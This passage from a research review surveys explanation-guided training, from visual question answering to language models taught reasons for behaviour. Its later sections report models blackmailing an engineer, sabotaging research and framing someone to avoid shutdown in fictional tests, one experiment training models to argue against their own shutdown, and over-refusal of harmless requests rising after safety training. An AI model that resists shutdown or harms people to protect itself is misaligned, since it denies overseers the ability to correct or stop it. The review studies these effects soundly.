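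Comparing real annotations with random ones overstates the value of the real ones. A random score in HINT only slightly changes some gradients, but a random mask in VisFIS may delete the cube and then train the network to answer "red" anyway. The same wrong mask is used throughout training, so the network is repeatedly taught something false. When Ying and colleagues randomised the annotations for one objective at a time, random sufficiency masks cut OOD accuracy to 36.7%, while random invariance annotations left it at 44.2%, slightly above the full method. The content of the annotations therefore mattered for sufficiency but not noticeably for invariance. A fairer baseline masks different random objects each time, so that no single wrong mask is reinforced. VisFIS still gained 4.7 points over that baseline.

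VisFIS also improved OOD accuracy in other settings, but by less than 7 points. On three other random splits of the same data, it gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points over ordinary training. The gain was 3.1 points on GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, and 2.5 points on VQA-HAT, where the annotations were the attention maps from the blurring experiment and the score covered only "other" questions. With random annotations, accuracy on both datasets fell below that of ordinary training. LXMERT, a stronger network than UpDn, gained only 1.1 points on CLEVR-XAI, from 73.8% to 74.8% (the gain was calculated before rounding).

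### When a plausible explanation goes with a correct answer

Average plausibility doesn't support the usual explanation for such gains, which is that the network's reasons have become more human. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between attributions and annotations, multiplied by 100. Average plausibility was 28.8 after ordinary training and 22.7 for VisFIS, which had the highest accuracy. Across all their UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

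For individual answers, the relationship between plausibility and correctness depended on the explanation's faithfulness, which was measured by keeping or erasing the objects the explanation ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with correctness.

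In the networks with the lowest average plausibility, about half of the implausible explanations were also in the worst category for faithfulness. They misdescribed the network, which often had the right answer. This explains how a network can be accurate while giving implausible explanations. The link between plausible explanations and correct answers does not show that plausible reasoning causes correct answers, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. An easy question could produce both a correct answer and a plausible explanation.

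They also asked whether measures of right reasoning can predict OOD accuracy. They used three measures that match the training objectives: accuracy when the network sees only the important objects, confidence when it sees only the unimportant ones, and stability when unimportant objects change. VisFIS improved all three, raising accuracy on the important objects from 48.8% to 76.7%. But across about 100 UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, ID accuracy alone predicted OOD accuracy with a correlation of 0.863 on networks held out from the fit. Adding the three measures gave 0.852, and adding average confidence on ID data gave 0.907, although adding confidence did not help for LXMERT.

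These forecasts compare networks that share a design, a dataset and a kind of shift. ID accuracy was informative because it rose and fell with OOD accuracy across these networks, but it could not have exposed a shortcut like the one in the X-ray example. So the result gives no reason to rank similar networks by these measures, but it provides little evidence about whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that raises ID accuracy.

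Accuracy on these tests may also be a poor measure of whether a model uses the image properly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether UpDn's answers depended on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying properly on those objects and 14% correctly while relying on them properly. On a version of VQA-HAT split as in VisFIS, the figures were 34% and 12%. If most correct answers don't require proper use of the image, a method that improves how a model uses the image may gain little accuracy, and a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of such an improvement.

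They therefore made a stricter test by editing the description of the relevant object that the network receives. For example, a cat becomes a dog, and the correct answer to the same question changes to "dog". UpDn scored 16% on this test. It scored 64% after training with corrected descriptions of the relevant objects, although the answer frequencies in training had not changed. Part of this gain may come from the test editing descriptions in much the same way as the training corrects them. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, also from 2024, Reich and Schultz point out that object detectors often misdescribe what is in the photograph, so methods such as HINT may train a network to rely on an object whose description lacks the relevant information. These methods were much more effective when the descriptions were corrected.

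### Masking the input or constraining the explanation

VisFIS combines objectives that change the input with objectives that constrain the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues tested them separately, on images where they controlled the shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs, and the task was to name the item of clothing. The outline of the item served as the rationale. They then added one of three shortcuts:

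- a coloured square in the top left corner, like a marker on a medical scan;
- a background that matches the class, such as a particular kind of animal or vehicle behind every shirt;
- a colour cast over the whole image, like the tint of a particular scanner.

The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the OOD test it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance for ten classes.

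Accuracy on this test shows whether a network can classify clothing without the shortcut, but not what it relies on, which two further tests measure. The foreground-only test shows the clothing on a plain background, and the shortcut-only test shows the square, background or tint with no clothing. The network's preference for the foreground is its accuracy on the first test minus its accuracy on the second. A network that uses only the coloured square would score about 10% on the first and 100% on the second, a preference of −90 points.

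Sufficiency, which here means training on extra copies of the images with everything but the clothing removed, raised OOD accuracy the most, by up to 4.8 points on average. Invariance and alignment, which constrain the saliency map, raised it by at most 1.6 points on average. They did much more for plausibility, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. However, the invariance penalty optimises almost exactly that share for the saliency maps used in training. The improvement carried over to closely related gradient methods but was weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the image. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar gap between guided and unguided methods in text.

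The two further tests confirmed that sufficiency had changed the networks' behaviour. When the shortcut was a coloured square or a strongly correlated background, accuracy rose on the foreground-only test, and the shortcut became less dominant on the shortcut-only test. Sufficiency helped less against the colour cast, because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing. It also did little when the shortcut was weak or absent, because the networks had little reliance on it to correct.

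A simple calculation helps to explain why masking did better. Take the earlier example with a core feature x_c, which is right in 90% of cases, and a shortcut x_s, which reverses in testing. Add a masked copy of each example in which x_s is 0, and give these copies a weight of λ. Training now minimises the average of

(y − w_c·x_c − w_s·x_s)² + λ(y − w_c·x_c)²

The solution is w_c = 0.8λ/(0.36 + λ) and w_s = 0.36(1 + λ)/(0.36 + λ). The core feature gets the larger weight once λ passes 0.82, compared with 0.45 for the gradient penalty. Masking also never reduces the shortcut's weight below 0.36, because the shortcut remains useful on the unmasked copies. In this linear model, masking is therefore a weaker remedy than the gradient penalty.

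The linear model can lower a gradient penalty only by relying less on the shortcut, but a deep network can lower it by changing its saliency map and little else, as Heo and colleagues showed. Masking removes the shortcut from the image, so the network cannot keep relying on it. Masking therefore probably did better in the experiments because saliency maps are unreliable, rather than because masking is inherently stronger.

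Models that behaved better did not produce more faithful maps either. Dembinsky and colleagues scored faithfulness by erasing pixels in the order given by each map and then in the reverse order. When backgrounds matched the class in 95% of images, the sufficiency objective improved OOD accuracy and the preference for the foreground, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. When coloured squares matched the class equally often, combining all four objectives had the same result, even though the maps shifted towards the clothing. The researchers suggest that the maps had shifted further than the models' behaviour.

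The benefits of the objectives did not reliably add up when the objectives were combined, which conflicts with the results of Ying and colleagues. The combined objective used the λ values chosen for each objective alone, so tuning them jointly might have given better results.

For the main results, the researchers chose the λ with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, although an appendix describes tuning on validation data. The gains are therefore close to the best that each objective could achieve. The researchers also did not test random masks, which would sometimes cover the coloured square too, so some of sufficiency's advantage might not depend on a correct outline of the clothing.

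Dembinsky and colleagues accept that constraining attributions during training can help when the target has a causal basis, as in work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target came from the physical stress around the crack's tip. They object to treating agreement with a rationale as proof that the network uses the intended evidence.

### Regularisation, information and explanation

A gain from explanation-guided training can come from three sources: extra regularisation, extra information from people, and a changed explanation. Because VisFIS has separate objectives, we can roughly estimate how much each source contributes. The table shows results for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, with plausibility on the same scale as before.

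| Training | OOD accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Masking random objects | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6 | 35.7 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| All four objectives | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Masking random objects uses no annotations, so its 2.3-point gain comes from regularisation. Masking only the unimportant objects adds another 1.8 points, which come from the information about which objects matter. This extra gain did not require more plausible explanations. On VQA-CPv2, by contrast, regularisation accounted for practically all of the gain from HINT and SCR.

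The effect of changing the explanation is harder to isolate. Adding alignment to sufficiency more than doubled plausibility but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, whereas alignment on its own raised accuracy by 4.8. The alignment loss also contains the annotations, so it gives the network much of the same information as the sufficiency loss, and its measured contribution depends on whether it is added first or last. When Ying and colleagues then added uncertainty and invariance, accuracy rose by a further 2.2 points while plausibility fell by 13. Better generalisation therefore did not require a more plausible explanation. In the X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues, a more plausible explanation was also not enough for GradMask to improve generalisation.

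## Language models and agents trained to give explanations

Unlike masks and highlighted words, which can only mark parts of an input, a written explanation can also state a rule, for example that an object is the odd one out because no other object is green. Researchers have trained language models and simulated agents to produce such explanations, hoping that the networks' behaviour will then depend on the reasons stated. As with masks, better performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data does not by itself show that the behaviour depends on those reasons.

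### Why the order matters

An explanation can enter training in four ways. The network can predict it as an extra output alongside the answer, write it after the answer, write it before the answer, or receive it as an input written by a person or another model. Chain of thought is an example of the third way, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. For an input x, an answer y and an explanation e, the probability of the whole text therefore splits in one of two ways:

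answer first: p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

explanation first: p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

If the model answers before it explains, the answer does not depend on the explanation. Training on explanations can then affect the answer only through weights that both tasks share, as with an extra output. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer, for better or worse. The model also does more computation before it answers, which could improve the answer regardless of what the explanation contains.

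The earlier two-feature example, in which the shortcut x_s reverses in testing but the core feature x_c does not, shows what shared weights can do. Suppose the network must also output an explanation that states the value of x_c, and this task has weight λ in the loss. Both outputs are linear functions of the same hidden units, and both losses are squared errors.

With one hidden unit, h = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s, both tasks must use the same weighted sum of the core feature and the shortcut. Once λ exceeds 1, the core feature gets the larger weight and test accuracy jumps from 0% to 90%. With two hidden units, one can carry the shortcut and the other the core feature, which brings both training losses to zero. The model then states the core feature correctly in every test explanation but gets every test answer wrong.

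Writing the explanation first would not fix this. The answer could still copy x_s, which gives a lower training loss than using the explanation.

### Agents that followed the feature they had to explain

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict explanations as an extra output. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. Software generated each explanation, a sentence about the object in front of the agent or about why its choice was right or wrong. The agents never received these sentences as input, so they didn't need them in testing. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Without explanations, agents partly learned a two-dimensional version of the task and stayed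 near chance in a three-dimensional one.

To test generalisation, the team trained agents to choose an object that was unique in colour, shape and texture, so they could earn the reward by using any of the three features. In testing, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents had to predict sentences that mentioned only one of the features, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

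Regularisation can't explain this difference, because the groups received the same rewards and did the same kind of extra prediction, and only the content of the sentences differed. In related tasks, sentences drawn at random from those possible in any room gave no benefit. Reconstructing the whole image was not enough either, although it supplies more information than a sentence. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from three seeds per condition and one family of artificial tasks.

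The agents relied on whichever feature the explanations named, so explanations that named a shortcut would presumably have taught them the shortcut. The explanations helped because they contained information about the task that the rewards did not provide. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predicting the same features in a non-linguistic form would probably work too.

The team also gave agents a wand that could change one property of an object, and three trials to discover by experiment which feature mattered in that episode. Success in a fourth trial earned ten times the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to experiment. Here the explanations included the name of the hidden feature, whereas agents without them had to infer it from the reward.

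Giving agents the sentences as input did not help, and could interfere with the benefit of predicting them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than a target. They also found that agents learned to predict the sentences much faster than they learned the task. Shared weights may therefore have helped because the agent had already learned the features needed to describe the objects by the time it learned to choose between them.

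### What an explanation can add for a pretrained model

Those agents started with no knowledge of language or the task. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) suggest that a pretrained language model may already know, or be able to infer, anything a person might explain about a task. They tested this on artificial data and three existing text datasets. According to Lampinen and colleagues' summary, using explanations as targets brought no improvement, but retrieving them during both training and testing had some positive effects. This is the reverse of what happened with the agents. One possible reason is that a retrieved explanation gives the model information when it answers, while a target can only teach it features it may already have.

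Other work on language models is more favourable to using explanations as training targets. Ludan, Meng and colleagues report in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023) that fine-tuning on explanations makes models less vulnerable to shortcuts. A 2022 study by Alexis Ross, Peters and Marasović found that self-rationalisation made models more robust when the fine-tuning set was small. This fits Hase and Bansal's argument, because explanations can add more information when there are few labelled examples.

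### Making the answer depend on the explanation

In the two-feature example, a model that reads an explanation can still ignore it. In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this in a system that answers multiple-choice commonsense questions. GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters, reads a few worked examples and writes an explanation supporting each possible answer. Writing only one explanation per question would often give the answer away. A much smaller model, T5-Base, then reads the question with each explanation and scores the answers, and only this model is trained.

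The training loss has two parts. One is the usual label loss with intact explanations. For the other, Wang and colleagues damage the explanations, either by hiding them or by replacing 30% of their words with random ones, and soften the target:

Q′ = (1 − ε)·Q + ε·U

Q puts all the probability on the correct answer, and U spreads it evenly across the choices. With five choices and ε = 0.5, the target for the correct answer falls from 1 to 0.6, and each wrong answer gets 0.1. T5-Base therefore learns to be less confident when it isn't given a sound explanation.

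They compared this with training on labels alone and with two self-rationalising versions of T5-Base, which learned from explanations that GPT-NeoX wrote. The table averages their results over four in-distribution (ID) datasets and over five out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, in which they trained on one dataset and tested on another. The simulation score, which they use to measure faithfulness, is how much an explanation helps another model predict T5-Base's answer.

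| Training of T5-Base | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 52.1 | 35.3 | – |
| Writes explanation, then answer | 46.1 | 30.8 | 14.5 |
| Writes answer, then explanation | 48.8 | 31.9 | 8.7 |
| Reads explanations, ordinary loss | 52.7 | 35.7 | 18.8 |
| PINTO | 54.8 | 37.7 | 21.1 |

Both self-rationalising versions did worse than a model trained on labels alone. The version that explains first had an accuracy of 24.9% when trained on one dataset and tested on another with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. Poor teaching material may be the reason, since GPT-NeoX itself answered only 38% of the questions correctly on one of the training datasets. Explaining first produced explanations that were more informative about the answer, but less accurate answers.

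PINTO beat label-only training in all five out-of-distribution tests, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Access to explanations accounts for little of this, because reading them with the ordinary loss added only 0.4 points on average. To check whether T5-Base used what it read, Wang and colleagues gave it explanations written for a different question. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for the ordinary loss. The drop removed most of PINTO's 3-point gain over label-only training on CommonsenseQA, but only about half of a similar gain on OpenBookQA, so some of the OpenBookQA gain did not depend on the explanations' content. Softened targets are a common form of regularisation, and no baseline used them without damaged explanations, so these results don't isolate their effect.

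### Self-rationalisation on 19 unfamiliar datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested self-rationalisation on a much wider range of OOD data. They fine-tuned two language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to judge whether a text supports a statement and then explain the judgement. The training examples came from e-SNLI, where people wrote the explanations, or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They varied the number of examples from 1 per class to the whole dataset and tried several ways of choosing them, which produced about 700 models.

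Nine of the 19 OOD datasets test inference between sentences, six test fact-checking on subjects such as climate change and COVID-19, and four test whether a machine-written summary is true to the original article. None of the datasets has reference explanations, so Yang and colleagues scored explanations with another language model trained on human judgements of whether an explanation is acceptable. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with crowd workers' ratings.

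The table shows averages over the 19 datasets for the model with the highest F1, the model with the highest explanation score, and their counterparts trained on the other source. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Training data | F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | e-FEVER, 128 per class | 63.2 | 30.7 |
| T5-Large | e-FEVER, all | 56.9 | 19.1 |
| T5-Large | e-SNLI, all | 56.3 | 34.3 |
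| OLMo-7B | e-SNLI, 128 per class | 55.7 | 30.3 |

The source of the training data mattered more than the method of choosing examples, and in-distribution (ID) results predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) results poorly. On ID data, OLMo-7B had an F1 of 86.0 after training on e-SNLI and 69.2 after training on e-FEVER. On the nine OOD datasets with three possible labels, training on e-FEVER gave the higher F1, 59.3 compared with 53.6 for e-SNLI.

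Across all the models scored, those with higher explanation scores usually had higher F1 scores, although the four in the table don't follow this pattern. Within a model, answers with better explanations were also more often correct, at least for scores below 60.

Part of this link is probably an artefact of the scoring, which measures whether the explanation supports the correct label, even when the model chose another one. Suppose explanations average 50 when the answer is right and 10 when it is wrong. A model with 50% accuracy would then score 30 overall and one with 70% accuracy would score 38, even though the more accurate model explains its correct answers no better. The crowd workers rated only correct answers, which avoids this problem. But Yang and colleagues chose most of the models in that study because their F1 scores were similar, so the ratings provide little evidence on whether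 more accurate models explain better.

A correct answer could also come with a worthless explanation. One version of OLMo-7B, trained on all of e-SNLI, correctly judged that a text supported the claim that Guns N' Roses is an American hard rock band, but its explanation was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." The model wrote its answer first, so the explanation could not affect the answer.

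Every fine-tuned model in the study learned to write explanations, with no label-only baseline for comparison, so the study does not show whether learning to explain improved OOD performance. On 15 of the 19 datasets, the model with the highest F1 score was more accurate than always giving the most common label, but training on the same examples without explanations might have worked as well.

### Explanations that keep up with changed behaviour

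A model can also learn to describe how it generally behaves, which is different from learning reasons to behave in a certain way. Such descriptions may stay accurate on new data while the behaviour gets worse, so whether the explanations generalise is a separate question from whether the behaviour does.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, study only the explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change without a particular cue, such as a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A. Other cues were the use of the first person in a story about a personal dispute, which might affect the model's verdict, and the user's stated role, which might affect whether it refused a request. To get correct explanations for training, the team ran the original model with and without each cue. During training, they penalised changes in the model's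 behaviour.

The behaviour still changed somewhat, so some of the training explanations were out of date. On new inputs where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

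The model could also explain behaviour it had learned from other data. Guo and colleagues added nonsense questions to the training data, with arbitrary answers but no explanations. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model that had learned to explain itself but had never seen nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance.

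They looked for a shared mechanism by copying internal activity from one prompt to another and measuring how this changed the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question. But the higher correlation suggests that the model trained with the penalty had learned to use the same internal features for its behaviour and its explanations, as in the two-feature network with a single hidden unit.

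This is good evidence that explanations can generalise, but not that explaining improves behaviour. In one experiment, the team added empathetic dialogues that make models more inclined to agree with the user, and the explanations also reflected that change.

### Changing the behaviour to match the explanation

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's explanations and behaviour to agree. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, separately, responds to a request of that type. A scoring function rates how well the description fits the response, and reinforcement learning uses the rating as a reward. Explanation training updates only the description, behaviour training updates only the response, and mixed training updates both.

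They first applied explanation training to imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for 100 coins, but learned to state the probability for only 50. For a sequence with h heads and t tails, the reward for stating a probability p was:

[h·log p + t·log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

This is highest when p equals the share of heads in the model's own sequence. After the team applied the method to 40 of the remaining coins, the stated probabilities also became more accurate for the 10 it had left out. R² for those 10 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement with the model's own flips and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. Teaching the model the true probabilities of the 40 coins gave an R² of 0.62.

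In the other experiment, Llama wrote rules for when it would refuse requests, and eight differently prompted copies of Llama judged whether its responses followed them. Consistency improved even for two categories of request excluded from training. But explanation training can make a model consistent by weakening its rule. In one example, a user wanted help identifying university applicants from minority backgrounds who might struggle with "traditional values". The original model stated a rule against discrimination but offered to help anyway. It refused after behaviour training, whereas after explanation training it was still willing to help, but its rule covered only severe harms such as instructions for making explosives. All eight judges considered both trained versions consistent.

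Behaviour training did generalise. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

The gain in safety did not make the stated rules more useful for predicting the model. Pres and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing Llama's rule. They measured the benefit of the rule as:

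(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Before training, Gemini was right 73.0% of the time without the rule, and the benefit was −0.09, so the rule slightly reduced its accuracy. Explanation training left accuracy without the rule at 73.2% but raised the benefit to 0.81, which implies an accuracy of about 95% with the rule. Behaviour training raised accuracy without the rule to 78.5%, but the benefit fell to −0.29, which implies that reading the rule reduced accuracy to about 72%.

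Training behaviour to match explanations therefore made it easier to predict, even for an observer who never saw the explanations. Pres and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of Llama's original rules. Responses that satisfy a vague rule tend to be generically cautious, which an observer can predict without the explanations. To support this account, the team cites a comparison model, which they rewarded for responses that it judged to fit its own values, without showing the judge any stated rule. Gemini's accuracy rose further, to 81.5%, so the greater predictability did not require an explanation.

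## Training language models on the reasons for a behaviour

Developers can train a language model on examples of good behaviour, but any set of examples fits more than one rule. If an assistant in the training data refuses to blackmail anyone, the model may learn a general respect for other people, or only a rule against blackmail. An explanation of the refusal could make clear which rule the developers meant, much as the sentences in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment determined whether agents chose objects by colour or by shape. A model that learns the reasons for a behaviour might then extend it to situations its training never covered.

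### Test dilemmas and advice to users

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix a fault in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In fictional tests a year earlier, Claude 4 models and other companies' models had sometimes done serious harm to protect themselves or their goals, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team traces the fault to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations in which the model had no tools, so in unfamiliar situations it relied on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this account.

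Most of the comparisons use the average rate of harmful actions in three test dilemmas, which concern blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22%. The team first wrote thousands of near-copies of these dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, and fine-tuned the model on them, using about 30 million tokens (word pieces) in total. The rate fell only to 15%.

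They then generated new responses to the near-copies with extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and work within society's rules. They deleted these instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still avoided the harmful option but discussed its ethical obligations at more length. Training on the best set of them cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

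"Reasons" here means the explanation that the user sees. None of this training data includes extended thinking, in which Claude reasons separately before it responds, so the experiments don't test training on hidden reasoning. They also measure what the model does, not whether its explanations are faithful.

The responses behind the 15% figure also included reasons, so the comparison is between brief reasons and fuller ones. In one of these responses, an assistant that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks.

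In the most successful data, the user rather than Claude faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round a safety rule for a good purpose, and Claude gives advice. Claude has nothing to gain and no action to take, so these conversations resemble the tests much less than the near-copies do. To produce them, the team had Claude write a scenario based on part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), edit the user's message, answer it under instructions to follow the constitution, and finally rewrite the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

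| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful actions in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Near-copies, good behaviour with brief reasons (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies, fuller discussion of values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without editing the users' messages | 2% |
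| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit that looks for a wider range of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

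The audit is the better evidence about generalisation. The drop from 22% to 15% after training on near-copies of the three test dilemmas shows that the model learned little from them, even for familiar situations. A low score after such training can also mislead developers, because they can no longer use the test to detect a broader problem.

### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude the reasons more directly by training it on documents that discuss the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that follow it. The documents imitate blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. The stories describe how a character reaches a decision as well as what it does. Neither the documents nor the stories are specifically about the test dilemmas, but training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With constitution documents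 in general, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

The team found that models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had not just memorised it. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

These results show that descriptions can change actions, but not which part of the descriptions caused the change. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team designed many of the stories to model good mental health, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, but concedes that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

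### A stated rule and an irrelevant sentence

With a much simpler behaviour, researchers can change one sentence and keep everything else the same. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems with worked solutions. Each solution ended with its answer in a box, a standard mathematical format. They then asked the model for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to maths, and counted how often it boxed its final answer.

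The examples fit two rules: "box every final answer" and "box the answers to maths problems". In a second version of the training data, every solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. In further versions, an irrelevant sentence replaced it. The solutions were otherwise identical.

| Sentence added to every training solution | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
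|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Several other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

Stating the rule raised boxing by 84 percentage points, but a sentence that doesn't mention boxes raised it by 52. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the reason. The content of the rule accounts for between 32 and 73 points, depending on which irrelevant sentence is the baseline. This is a milder version of the result in visual question answering, where random annotations worked as well as human ones.

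De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect of the irrelevant sentences. They suggest that the most effective one may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that the sentence becomes a cue. If s stands for writing the added sentence, the chance of a boxed answer is:

P(box) = P(s) · P(box | s) + P(no s) · P(box | no s)

In training, the sentence always comes before a box, so the model may learn to connect the two whatever the sentence says. Suppose it starts 90% of its non-maths answers with the sentence, and boxes 60% of those answers and 10% of the rest. It would then box 55% of its non-maths answers overall (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the sentence states the rule, the 60% might rise to 99%, because the sentence's meaning also affects what the model writes next, and the overall figure would be 90%. This would explain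 why any sentence has some effect and why the rule has a larger one, but not why the effects of the irrelevant sentences differ so widely.

Other checks support the view that the model follows its own statement. In one, the team removed the boxed answer from the training loss, so the model was trained to write the rule but not to follow it. It still boxed 97.4% of non-maths answers. In another, the team began the responses of six larger models with a conditional rule, such as boxing only gift suggestions, and all six boxed more answers in the named category. These models had no special training on boxes, so they were using an existing ability to follow such instructions.

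The rule did not have to come first. When the team spread it evenly over the first five sentences of the solutions, a related model boxed 95.6% of non-maths answers. But the box comes at the end of a solution, so the model could still state the rule before applying it.

The stated rule is a minimal reason, because it specifies what to do in general but not why boxes are useful. It also makes the model box more answers, which is not always better. De la Fuente and Conmy point out that nobody would normally want a box around every answer, and a reader of the 150 examples could sensibly conclude that boxes are for maths. Stating the rule helped because it showed the model which of two reasonable rules the researchers had chosen.

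### Reasons for caring about animals

The animal-welfare experiment comes closer to *Teaching Claude Why*. De la Fuente and Conmy collected 500 everyday questions involving animals, on subjects such as food, pests and pets, and prepared three sets of 2,500 answers. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the first set from a short statement of principles, under which moral consideration should depend on the capacity to suffer. For the second set, it rewrote each answer to make the moral reasons more explicit. For the third, the control, it kept each rewritten answer's recommendation but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones.

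One question is whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outside. All three answers recommend moving it. The rewritten answer says that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the control says that moving the spider avoids mess.

The team trained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each set and tested the resulting models on 200 new prompts, including requests for roleplay and creative writing. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare. Models trained on the initial or the rewritten answers scored higher than the untrained model and the control. They also answered coding and science questions normally, without bringing up animal welfare where it was irrelevant.

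The control data also contains reasons, so the experiment compares moral reasons with practical ones, not reasons with no reasons. A second problem is that the score measures expressed concern, which the control removes from the training data. A model trained on the control data could learn to spare every spider to avoid a mess and still get a low score. The result shows that a model trained on moral language uses it on new subjects, but it is weaker evidence on whether moral reasons lead to different recommendations. Counting how often each model recommends the kinder option would test that directly.

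The team ran a parallel experiment with a harmful trait, training models to argue against their own shutdown on the grounds that their accumulated context and unfinished work would disappear. In 36 simulated conversations, the model whose training answers gave the most explicit personal reasons resisted shutdown most strongly. The control was weaker than in the animal experiment, because its answers still recommended keeping the system running and warned of lost context. But the result suggests that training on reasons can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

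### Better answers and more varied data

In the advice experiment, rewriting the answers lowered the figure from 19% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that this works by teaching ethical reasoning. But Claude's instructions were to bring the whole answer into line with the constitution, which could also change its tone, thoroughness and advice. Changing only the reasons, or improving everything except the reasons, would test the hypothesis.

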